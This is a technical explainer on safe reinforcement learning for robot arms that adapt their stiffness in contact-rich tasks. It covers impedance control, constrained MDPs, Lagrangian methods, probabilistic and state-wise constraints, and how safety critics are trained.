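# Safe reinforcement learning for robot stiffness adaptation: constrained MDPs, safety critics and what they guarantee

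## Contact, stiffness and reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning for stiffness adaptation, a robot arm learns by trial and error how firmly to push on the things it touches, while a second mechanism is meant to keep the contact force under a limit. In many recent systems, this mechanism is a neural network that estimates, before each action, the chance that the action will lead to excessive force. These estimates can be wrong, and much of the subject concerns how far they fall short of guaranteeing that the force will stay under the limit.

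Laying electric cable inside walls is one job that calls for such a robot. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, simplified this job into an experiment in which an arm without a camera pushes a peg 30 mm across through a maze with a channel 50 mm wide. The arm detects the walls only through a sensor that measures the wrench (three forces and three torques), so it has to touch a wall to find the next bend. It also has to push past loose obstacles in the channel. The arm can't reach the exit without contact, but pushing too hard can damage the arm or the wall.

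Fitting a peg into a hole by feel poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Roboticists call such work contact-rich. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey with the same first author as the maze experiment, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for tasks that need sustained and changing contact, with motion and force tightly coupled. Their definition includes grinding, massage and insertion, but excludes throwing a ball, because the contact is momentary, and simple pick-and-place, because the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed.

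### The arm as a spring

Most industrial robots control position, which means the motors apply whatever torque brings the arm to the commanded point. This works well for spray-painting and welding, where the forces between tool and workpiece are negligible, but badly for tasks that involve contact, because the arm presses hard against a rigid surface if the commanded point is slightly behind it. Commanding a force instead leaves the position uncontrolled, so an arm told to push with constant force in empty space accelerates until it hits something.

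The standard remedy goes back to Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985). A robot cannot dictate both the force and the motion at a point of contact, he argued, because the object on the other side always determines one of them. What the controller can set is the relation between the two, which engineers call impedance. The simplest useful relation is that of a spring with a damper:

F = K · (x_d − x) + D · (v_d − v)

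Here x_d is the position the arm should reach, x is its actual position, and v_d and v are the corresponding velocities. K is the stiffness, the force in newtons for each metre between the two positions (N/m). D is the damping, which resists differences in velocity and so reduces oscillation. The spring is virtual. Software computes F hundreds of times a second and converts it into motor torques.

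Designers usually calculate the damping D from the stiffness K, so a learning system needs to choose only the stiffness. A mass m on a spring of stiffness K no longer overshoots its resting point once the damping reaches 2√(Km). The usual rule, D = 2ζ√K, takes the mass as one kilogram and sets the damping to a fraction ζ of that value. Zhang and colleagues used ζ = 0.707 in the maze, at which an ideal spring overshoots by about 4 per cent and then settles. This gives a damping of about 24 N·s/m at a stiffness of 300 N/m and about 45 N·s/m at 1,000 N/m.

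Now suppose the target lies 1 cm inside a rigid wall and the arm has come to rest against the surface. The velocity term is zero, so the force is the stiffness times 0.01 m, which is 3 N at 300 N/m and 10 N at 1,000 N/m. The force can be higher at first contact, because the wall also has to stop the moving mass of the arm.

The soft arm could also press with 10 N if its target lay 3.3 cm inside the wall. The two settings differ in how much an error in the wall's expected position changes the force. If the wall is 5 mm nearer than expected, the soft arm presses with an extra 1.5 N and the stiff one with an extra 5 N.

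### Why one stiffness is not enough

If a controller never places the target more than 3 cm ahead of the arm, an arm with a stiffness of 300 N/m can push with at most 9 N, so it can't move an obstacle that needs 12 N to move. At 1,000 N/m it moves the obstacle easily, but the same 3 cm step into a solid wall produces 30 N. Zhang and colleagues saw the problem with low stiffness in their maze, where an arm fixed at 300 N/m got stuck among the obstacles.

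*Imp-ACT* (Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues, 2026) tested three controllers on a real robot arm. Each made 25 attempts at wiping a whiteboard and 25 at pushing a two-pin plug into a socket with about 1 mm of tolerance. Two of the controllers had a fixed stiffness, one of 200 N/m and the other of 1,000 N/m. The third varied its stiffness between those values along the direction of motion and stayed at 200 N/m sideways. The controllers learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the mechanics of contact are the same.

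| Controller | Plug insertions that succeeded | Average peak force, wiping | Time to wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 200 N/m | 15 of 25 | 45.0 N | 25.6 s |
| Fixed, 1,000 N/m | 18 of 25 | 94.4 N | 16.9 s |
| Variable | 19 of 25 | 43.2 N | 20.3 s |

The stiff arm was fast and pressed about twice as hard as the others. The soft arm was slow and failed more often with the plug. With variable stiffness, the arm pressed about as lightly as the soft arm and was faster, though not as fast as the stiff one. It completed one more insertion than the stiff arm, but that difference means little in 25 attempts, and the force figures cover only successful attempts. The stiffness the variable controller used in each task is more informative. On average it peaked at 547 N/m when wiping and at 299 N/m when inserting the plug, so a single value fixed in advance would have been wrong for one of the two tasks.

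Variable impedance control means changing the stiffness or damping during a task. *Variable impedance control and learning* (Abu-Dakka and Saveriano, 2020) traces the concept to Ikeura and Inooka, who in 1995 varied the damping of a robot that cooperated in lifting tasks. Others later added variable stiffness. However, stiffening the virtual spring while it is stretched adds energy and can make contact unstable. Someone or something must also choose the stiffness from moment to moment. Engineers can write rules for a known task, or people can demonstrate it, but neither helps much in an unknown maze that nobody can see into, which is why reinforcement learning is useful there.

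### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by trying them and scoring the results. At each step it receives a state, a set of numbers describing the situation, which in the maze might be the measured wrench and the position of the peg. The program then picks an action, such as a small displacement of the target together with a stiffness. The world moves to a new state, and the program receives a reward, a number its designers define, which might grow as the peg nears the exit. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one run from start to finish.

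The aim is a policy that maximises the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90 per cent as much. The discount factor therefore determines how far ahead rewards still have much effect on the policy, and it matters at least as much when the program predicts danger instead of reward.

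To compare actions, many algorithms learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Nobody has to wait until the end of an episode to learn it, because the values of neighbouring steps must agree:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A neural network makes a guess for the left side, the algorithm compares it with the reward just received plus the discounted guess for the next step, and a small adjustment brings the two closer. The network is learning partly from its own guesses, so an error in one region of states can spread to others. The safety critics of later systems use nearly the same equation, with violations (events in which the force exceeds its limit) taking the place of rewards.

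Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a Q-function (the critic) together. Some of them learn off-policy, meaning they can use data from earlier policies or from a different source, such as a script that deliberately bumps the arm into walls. This is valuable on a robot because every attempt takes time and wears the hardware.

Two off-policy algorithms recur in work on safe contact. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains an actor to output the single action that the critic rates highest in each state. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the algorithm of the same name (SAC), which trains an actor to sample actions from a learned distribution. SAC rewards the actor for randomness as well as for success at the task, which encourages exploration.

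### Stiffness as something to learn

A policy could output motor torques, joint positions or a target for the end-effector (the hand or tool at the end of the arm). In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared these options and argued for a policy that outputs both an end-effector target and the stiffness and damping with which the arm should pursue it. Earlier researchers had learned stiffness schedules for individual joints, starting from an initial trajectory. In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019) also let a policy choose the impedance of each joint.

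The policy runs in a decision loop and the controller in a faster control loop. In the experiments of Martín-Martín and colleagues, the policy chose an action 20 times a second and the controller computed torques 500 times a second. About 25 control cycles therefore passed between decisions, and if the arm struck something in that interval, only the virtual spring softened the impact.

Their results support variable stiffness, but not in every case. In a simulated door-opening task, a policy with fixed low stiffness could not overcome the door's friction, and one with fixed high stiffness opened the door but applied larger forces. Fixed medium stiffness did as well as variable stiffness and learned faster, because the designers had happened to choose a suitable value. Learning to vary stiffness therefore offers little benefit when a single good value exists and is already known.

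When wiping a table of unknown height and varying friction, however, the variable policy wiped the most and earned the highest reward. Its mean force was 28 N, below the arm's rated payload of 40 N. The force could still have risen well above 40 N at times, because the learning problem only slightly penalized exceeding the payload and did not prevent it. On a real arm, without further training, the policy wiped the board successfully in 8 of 10 trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered a separate safety stop.

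### Safety while learning and safety in use

A penalty has a further weakness, which is that the program must exceed the limit, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid doing so. The survey by Zhang and colleagues accordingly divides the field in two. Safe exploration reduces unsafe actions during learning. Safe execution keeps the robot within its constraints once people have put it to work. (In places the survey also glosses the pair as learning before contact and learning during contact, which is a different division. The sense of training and use is the one that matters for judging a claim of safety.)

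A system that is safe after training may have been unsafe while learning. Zhang and colleagues ran their finished maze policy 100 times in simulation without a violation, but the system had repeatedly broken the force limit during training. Those violations were harmless in simulation but might have destroyed a real arm. The usual solution is to train in simulation and transfer the policy to the robot, which means the policy is first exposed to real friction and sensor noise in use. Some researchers prefer to make exploration gentler. *Learning Impedance Actions for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Tasks* describes a system that learns a restricted set of motions and stiffnesses from demonstrations and then explores within it, so that a real arm could practise peg-in-hole tasks directly.

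### What "safe" can mean

Robotics papers with "safe" in the title may support that claim in quite different ways. Often, the researchers ran the system a number of times and counted violations. The 100 maze runs without a violation are evidence of this kind, and they support a claim of safety under conditions like those of the test.

Other work offers a proof, which holds for every case that meets its assumptions. A control barrier function, for example, is a mathematical condition on each command that keeps a system inside a safe set. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues give methods of this type the top grade for strength of guarantee, but they note that the methods need a reasonably accurate model and that disturbances can break the guarantee. A proof also covers only the property proved. A proof of stability may show that an arm returns to rest after a disturbance while allowing the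 force to exceed its limit on the way.

A guarantee by construction is narrower but depends least on learning. If the controller caps stiffness at 1,000 N/m and keeps every target within 3 cm of the arm, the virtual spring cannot pull with more than 30 N, however poor the learned policy is. This guarantee does not cover the impact when a moving arm first hits a wall.

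## What the constraint in a constrained MDP requires

Capping the virtual spring does not protect against the first impact, so designers usually write the force limit into the learning problem as well. The standard way to do this is with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards, and sets a limit on the accumulated cost.

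| Symbol | Meaning | For an arm feeling its way along a wall |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Readings of wrench and position |
| A | Actions | A small displacement of the target and a stiffness |
| P | Dynamics: the probability of each next state, given the present state and action | How arm and wall respond, which the program does not know |
| μ | Start distribution | Where the peg begins |
| r, γ | Reward and its discount | Progress towards the exit |
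| c, γ_risk | Cost and its discount | 1 if the force exceeds its limit, otherwise 0 |
| d | Limit on the expected total cost | For example 0.01 |

The program looks for a policy π that solves the following problem:

maximise J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γ_risk·c₁ + γ_risk²·c₂ + … ] ≤ d

E is the expected value, an average over start positions and any randomness in the dynamics or the policy. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

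Because the constraint applies only to an average, the best policy may take risks some of the time. Suppose a firm push earns more reward but breaks the force limit in 4 per cent of episodes, while a gentle push never does. If at most 1 per cent of episodes may break the force limit, the best policy pushes firmly in one episode out of four, which brings the overall rate to exactly 1 per cent. Lu, Lin and colleagues note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) that the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

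### Putting a price on violations

Most algorithms for CMDPs use the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every violation subtracts λ from the reward. Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then compares the policy's cost with the limit and corrects the price:

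λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d))

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Researchers call such methods primal-dual, the policy being the primal variable and the price the dual one. In the off-policy versions that *SGPC* (2026) describes, one critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost, and the policy learns to maximise the first estimate minus λ times the second.

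The multiplier λ changes only after the cost does, so it lags behind the policy. With d = 0.01 and α = 10, a policy that violates the limit in 5 per cent of episodes raises λ by 0.4 in one update. If the violations then stop completely, λ falls by only 0.1 per update, because the cost cannot drop below zero. The policy stays too cautious for several updates, then λ falls too far and the violations return. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, both the classical update and a version based on a standard industrial controller still oscillate and often break their limits. Their own update rule reduced violations by up to 74 per cent but did not eliminate them.

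The usual proofs do not rule out such swings. Lu and colleagues explain that these proofs typically cover a mixture of all the policies from training, with one drawn at random for each use. If half the policies cause violations in 2 per cent of episodes and the other half cause none, the mixture meets a 1 per cent limit, but in practice engineers keep only the final policy, which may belong to the worse half. Lu and colleagues proved that a modified method brings the final policy itself within an error ε of the limit, after a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. The proof covers small problems with finitely many states and a simple class of policies for larger ones, but not deep neural networks.

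Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds on an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last one, and it adds the cost limit as a condition on every update. However, this condition depends on estimates. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists both CPO and the Lagrangian versions of several popular algorithms as having no theoretical guarantee of safety, during training or after it.

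A more recent method, which Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues present in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comes closer to safety throughout training. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction of greatest reward without letting the estimated cost drift over its limit. They proved that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks with more trial episodes per update. When they trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat, their method beat CPO on both safety and reward, and beat a Lagrangian method on safety with similar reward. A fixed penalty did about as well when its weight suited the task, but nobody knew the right weight in advance. The experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on step size and number of episodes, so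 the good results are empirical evidence that the proof does not cover.

Some papers formulate a system's aim as a CMDP without running this optimisation. SRL-VIC, the maze system of Zhang and colleagues, instead uses a learned critic to screen individual actions and a recovery policy to replace the risky ones.

### What a yes-or-no cost adds up to

The cost in many robot systems records only whether a violation has happened. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, set c to 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, and end the episode at the first violation. At most one term in the cost sum can then differ from zero. If the first violation comes at step t, the total cost of the episode is γ_risk^t, and if there is no violation, it is 0. Averaging over episodes gives

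J_c(π) = Σ_t γ_risk^t · P(first violation at step t)

With γ_risk = 1, J_c is the probability that an episode contains a violation. A smaller γ_risk gives later violations less weight, so J_c falls below that probability.

Discounting can make the cost much smaller than the probability of a violation. At γ_risk = 0.9, a policy that is certain to cause a violation at step 100 has a cost of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, which is well within a cost limit of 0.01. At γ_risk = 0.99, the same policy has a cost of 0.37 and exceeds the limit. With the lower discount factor, a policy that is certain to cause a violation still meets the limit if the violation is at least 44 steps away, which is 2.2 seconds for an arm that chooses 20 actions a second.

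*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) relates discounting to episodes of random length. At γ_risk = 0.9, the discounted cost equals the chance of a violation in an imaginary episode that has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step and lasts ten steps on average. If the real task lasts hundreds of steps, the constraint covers little more than the task's beginning. A safety critic repeats the calculation at every step, so it can predict a distant violation as the arm approaches it, though perhaps too late to avoid it.

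Even without discounting, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of 15 violations over 1,500 episodes. If the episodes are independent, a policy that exactly meets the limit has a 0.99^1500 chance of no violations, about 3 in 10 million. A 95 per cent chance of no violations in all 1,500 would require a limit of about one violation in 29,000 episodes.

Violations during learning add to this. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, point out that a program learning purely online from a binary failure signal cannot avoid them entirely. Data collected beforehand can help the task policy avoid some of these failures, but only because the data already includes failures that happened in simulation or under supervision.

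### Four readings of "stay within the limit"

The table compares expected cost with three other ways to state a safety requirement. Here c_t is the cost at step t, and δ and ξ are small tolerances.

| Reading | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[ Σ γ_risk^t · c_t ] ≤ d | Violations in every episode, if they are few or late enough |
| Probability over an episode | P(no violation in the episode) ≥ 1 − δ | Violations in a fraction δ of episodes |
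| Limit at every step | E[ c_t ] ≤ ξ for each t | A small risk at each step that accumulates, unless ξ = 0 |
| Almost-sure satisfaction | P( Σ γ_risk^t · c_t ≤ d ) = 1 | Any pattern of violations that fits the budget d |

The top two conditions coincide when the cost is binary, episodes end on violation and γ_risk = 1. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and continue after a violation, and the constraint allows an average of 1 per cent of steps over the force limit. A policy could then exceed the limit for one step in every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

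Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much stricter the limit on the average has to be. If an episode has T + 1 steps, numbered 0 to T, and the expected share of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T + 1), then the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so the whole episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the permitted share of unsafe steps is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

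This stricter average may cost some reward. Suppose the arm, whenever it exceeds the limit, stays over it for 20 steps. The tightened average then allows a violation in only 0.05 per cent of episodes, although the original requirement would have allowed 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues bounded the loss. If P* is the best reward under the probability constraint and P̂* the best under the tightened average, then

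P̂* ≤ P* ≤ P̂* + λ̂* · δ · T/(T + 1)

Here λ̂* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the tightened constraint, roughly the reward gained per unit of loosening. The two problems have nearly the same best reward when safety requires giving up little reward or when δ is very small, provided λ̂* does not grow sharply as δ shrinks. The upper bound assumes that the policy class can represent every possible policy, and neural networks add an approximation error. The theorem compares ideal solutions and does not guarantee that training will find either of them.

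Discounting weakens the link between the two constraints. Mestres and colleagues derived by how much, using a constraint that discounts both the violations and the allowance for them. In a 100-step episode with δ = 0.01, their formula limits the chance of violation to 1 per cent without discounting and 1.7 per cent with a discount of 0.99. With a discount of 0.9, the upper bound is about 3,400 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Designers can restore the guarantee by tightening the limit further, but this makes the policy more cautious. Mestres and colleagues still used a discount below 1 because it worked better in practice.

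Algorithms rarely use the whole-episode probability directly, because it isn't a sum of costs for each step. Whether the episode is still safe after a safe step depends on the earlier steps, which the ordinary state may not record. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes how adding a number to the state turns the problem back into a CMDP. Ending the episode at the first violation has a similar effect, since any episode still running has been safe so far.

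A limit at every step may be no stricter than a limit on the total if it tolerates a small chance of violation. A 0.1 per cent chance of violation at each of 100 steps gives a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one violation over the episode, if the steps are independent. Much recent work therefore requires that no step violate the limit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, require this from every possible starting state. They train a neural network to set a separate Lagrange multiplier λ for each state, because a single multiplier tends to make the policy too cautious in safe states and too risky near hazards.

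Because the Lagrange multiplier lags behind violations, the method also adds a penalty on the square of the predicted cost, which takes effect at once, and trains the multiplier network towards a target calculated from the current violations. Across eight simulated movement and navigation tasks, it gave the best overall balance of reward and cost, while methods with a single multiplier or an earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly.

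In its original form, the constraint requires the discounted sum of future violations to be exactly zero. Discounting does not weaken this requirement, because even 0.9^100 is more than zero. In those experiments, however, the researchers relaxed the limit to 0.1, with a discount of 0.99, to avoid excessive caution. A single violation 230 steps ahead stays within that limit even if it is certain to happen, because 0.99^230 is just under 0.1.

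Almost-sure satisfaction requires every episode to stay within its budget, apart from events of probability zero. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, showed how to pursue this with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. They add the remaining safety budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes at each step according to

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_risk

If the policy can observe the remaining budget z, an arm allowed five steps over its force limit could behave differently with one step left than with all five. Once z drops below zero, the policy receives an infinite penalty instead of its normal score. Any chance of exceeding the budget makes the expected penalty infinite, so if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it must stay within budget with probability one.

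Software can't train with an infinite penalty, so the experiments used a finite one, which made the exact result an approximation. On a pendulum task, all of Sauté RL's test episodes stayed within budget, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian methods each had some that exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few of Sauté RL's episodes also exceeded the budget. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and above produced more, probably for numerical reasons. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

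Sootla and colleagues also found that, on the double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method kept their average cost within the limit even though some episodes were about as unsafe as those of an algorithm with no constraint. The two methods met the limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. This happened even though the pendulum's motion was deterministic.

A robot in contact with unknown surfaces may be unable to do useful work while satisfying its constraint almost surely. If any movement could hit a hidden edge too hard, the arm is certain to stay within its force limit only if it doesn't move. A limit on expected cost, or on the probability of a violation over the whole episode, at least lets designers state how much risk they accept.

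### Just over the limit and far over it

A binary cost also ignores how far the robot exceeds the force limit. If the limit is 40 N, a 41 N contact and a 400 N crash both have a cost of 1. Under a constraint that allows violations in 1 per cent of episodes, a policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes is acceptable and one that reaches 41 N in 2 per cent is not, though most engineers would prefer the second policy.

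Thananjeyan and colleagues chose binary costs because they are easier to provide than graded ones. This is a strong argument when a person has to judge from camera images whether something has gone wrong, but a weaker one for contact force, because the sensor that detects the violation also measures its size. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses a graded cost, max(h, 0), where h is how far the system is beyond its limit. For the arm, h could be the measured force minus 40 N, which would give the light contact a cost of 1 and the crash a cost of 360.

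With a graded cost, the limit on expected cost is no longer simply a probability. A limit of 0.5 N of expected excess force allows 0.5 N too much in every episode or 50 N too much in one episode out of a hundred. The amount of excess force also doesn't necessarily reflect the damage, since an arm may tolerate 10 N over its force limit indefinitely but break at 100 N over. A binary cost avoids these difficulties by treating every violation as equally unacceptable, which is reasonable if the designers set the force limit at the point where damage begins.

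However, a binary cost gives the learning program little warning that the robot is close to becoming unsafe. When Mestres and colleagues used only a yes-or-no result for each whole episode, learning tended to stall. They switched to a cost for each step that rises slightly as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, then jumps when the robot crosses it. This cost is never lower than the corresponding binary cost, so their probability bound still holds.

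Designers can also set both a soft and a hard limit. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) separates soft limits, which mark the normal operating range, from hard limits, where the vehicle would physically fail and the episode ends. A robot arm could have a soft limit at 40 N and a hard limit at the force that damages its wrist, with a much smaller tolerance for exceeding the hard limit.

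## How a safety critic learns risk and how far ahead it looks

A CMDP limits a policy's cost averaged over whole episodes, but a robot arm deciding whether to push needs a risk estimate for one action in one state. In many systems, this estimate comes from a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and outputs the discounted probability of a future violation. The critic is a Q-function trained on violations instead of rewards. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that Recovery RL and SRL-VIC later adopted. Its method, SQRL, trains the critic on an easier task where failures do little harm, then uses it to screen actions on a harder one.

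### The equation

The critic should satisfy the following equation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E averages over their possible values. The value is 1 in a violating state. In any other state, it is the expected value one step later, multiplied by the risk discount γ_risk. The factor (1 − c), which the ordinary equation for rewards does not have, is there because an episode ends at its first violation. It also keeps the value from rising above 1.

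Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and an arm is sliding towards a corner where the force is certain to exceed its limit three steps from now. The violating state has a value of 1, the state before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and the present state 0.51. If the arm had only an even chance of hitting the corner, the values before the corner would be half as large.

A risk discount below 1 combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen, as discounting also does in the cost of a whole episode. At γ_risk = 0.8, a value of about 0.4 could mean an even chance of a violation at the next step or a certain violation four steps away. A system that compares the value with a fixed threshold responds the same way to both.

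Thananjeyan and colleagues also considered a simpler critic that scores states without actions. Such a critic can detect danger only once the robot is in a dangerous state, whereas one that scores each action lets the system replace a bad action before carrying it out. In their plots for a simulated navigation task, moving down gets a higher risk score than moving up when the robot is just above a wall.

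Srinivasan and colleagues used the recursive equation because the critic has to account for violations several steps ahead as well as immediate ones. An ordinary classifier could learn to predict the immediate ones from labelled examples. To cover later ones, the recursion propagates the label of a recorded violation back, one step at a time, to the states that led up to it.

### Training the network

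The training data are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the cost label and the next state. For each transition, the algorithm computes a target, which is the right-hand side of the equation with the network's own estimate in place of the true Q_risk. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared loss:

loss = ½ · ( estimate − target )²

The estimate that minimises squared loss is the average of the targets. If a push has a target of 1 in three cases out of ten and 0 in the other seven, the best estimate is 0.3. The critic's output can therefore be read as a probability, provided the network has enough data and can tell different situations apart.

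Because the target contains the network's own estimate, every adjustment to the network would also move the target, and learning could become unstable. The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy that supplies the targets and changes slowly. In most of the Recovery RL tasks, each update moves the copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current network, so halving the gap between them takes about 140 updates. In the simulated manipulation tasks, the figure is 0.02 per cent, and halving the gap takes about 3,500 updates.

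Thananjeyan and colleagues end the network with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Some implementations may not do this. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), the doctoral thesis of SRL-VIC's first author, lists a linear output for the critic, which would allow estimates below 0 or above 1.

Recovery RL also trains two copies of the critic from different starting weights and uses the larger of their two risk estimates. Algorithms that learn from rewards commonly use the smaller of two estimates, because a policy trained to choose actions with high estimates will favor those whose estimates are too high. For risk, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, so using the larger one is slightly more cautious. Both copies can still err in the same direction if they learned from the same incomplete data. Other methods deliberately bias the risk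 estimate upward by much more.

### Whose violations the critic predicts

The risk of an action depends on what the robot does next, so a critic estimates risk under a particular policy. In Recovery RL, this is the filtered policy, which takes the task policy's proposed action if the critic scores it at or below the risk threshold ε_risk and otherwise takes an action from the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on data from the filtered policy because the task policy never acts unfiltered.

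The risk estimate can differ greatly depending on which policy the critic evaluates. If a task policy would drive the arm into a wall three steps from now, but a recovery policy can always stop it on the last step, the risk is high under the task policy alone and close to zero under the filtered policy. An exact critic for the filtered policy would correctly accept the next two steps, because the arm can still stop after them.

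An action is dangerous when it makes a violation unavoidable. A heavy arm moving quickly may be able to stop before a collision if it brakes now, but not if it continues for one more step. An exact critic gives braking a low risk score and continuing a high one, even if the collision is several steps away. The critic's horizon must therefore cover at least the time between the last chance to stop and the collision.

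The definition is also circular, since the critic determines which actions pass the filter, and the filter determines the policy whose risk the critic estimates. If the recovery policy improves, actions that used to be dangerous become acceptable, and the critic's old risk estimates are too high until further training corrects them.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a related problem with old data. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random and causes many violations. Suppose it makes a cautious move and, half the time, drives into a wall two steps later. With their usual discount of 0.7, the critic scores the cautious move at 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.245, well above their usual threshold of 0.1. The critic would reject that move even after the policy had learned to continue safely, because the stored examples still show what the earlier policy did next.

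They solve this by collecting the critic's data with the filter in place and training the critic on a small, separate store of recent episodes. During pre-training, they also choose actions that score just below the threshold, because these best reveal whether the boundary between safe and unsafe actions is in the right place. In a test with a simulated walking robot, continuing to train the critic on the harder task gave a much higher reward than freezing it, which they attribute to the critic being less overly pessimistic.

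Their implementation departs from the theory in one respect. It draws the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy, whereas the equation uses the filtered one. This is because the untrained critic rates most actions as likely to fail, so filtering at that stage would reject most of the safe actions too. The resulting critic learns from states that the filtered policy visits, but its targets are computed as if the filter were absent from the next step onwards. It therefore tends to err on the side of caution, overestimating the risk defined in the equation wherever the filter would have prevented a violation.

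Sampling the next action a′ from the current policy, as Recovery RL's loss function also does, reduces the influence of old behaviour because the target no longer depends on the action that an earlier policy took next. Some influence remains because the network still learns mostly about the states that earlier policies visited and extrapolates to the rest.

### Staging violations in advance

If every label in the data is 0, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies the equation. The critic therefore needs examples of violations. Relying on the task policy to produce them means uncontrolled collisions during learning. Researchers can instead collect offline data beforehand, deliberately causing violations in simulation or under supervision.

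The data need not show how to do the task. For Recovery RL's navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and drove it towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated object extraction task, where a gripper must lift a red block without toppling the others, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its motion near the block. For SRL-VIC, Zhang and colleagues moved the simulated arm to one of six points in the maze, shifted slightly each time, and commanded a move of random size and direction.

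In some tasks, even deliberate attempts to cause violations produce few of them. The table also includes *Bresa* (2025), a successor to SRL-VIC that checks risk more often, and a later system that adds limits on the controller's energy. The figures for these two come from Zhang.

| Offline data | Transitions | With a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, first navigation task | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
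| Recovery RL, second navigation task | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Recovery RL, maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Recovery RL, object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Recovery RL, object extraction near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Recovery RL, obstacle avoidance on a real surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |
| SRL-VIC, maze | 40,018 | 185 | 0.5% |
| Bresa, maze | 50,000 | 6,034 | 12.1% |
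| Energy-limited system, maze | 40,000 | 1,363 | 3.4% |

Rare violations slow the critic's learning. SRL-VIC pre-trains its critic with 10,000 updates, each on 256 transitions. If the program draws these at random, a batch contains 1.2 violations on average, and about three batches in ten contain none. In object extraction, the 363 violations are easier to learn from because each update uses 1,000 transitions, about 18 of which contain a violation.

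The squared loss also gives every transition the same weight. In SRL-VIC's data, there are about 215 safe transitions for each violation. Scoring all of them 0.07 too high adds about as much to the total loss as giving the violation a score of 0. This matters when the network can't perfectly separate violations from safe transitions, because it then gives similar transitions their average score. If 10 violations look much like 90 safe pushes, the loss is lowest when all 100 score about 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.25 that Recovery RL used for object extraction.

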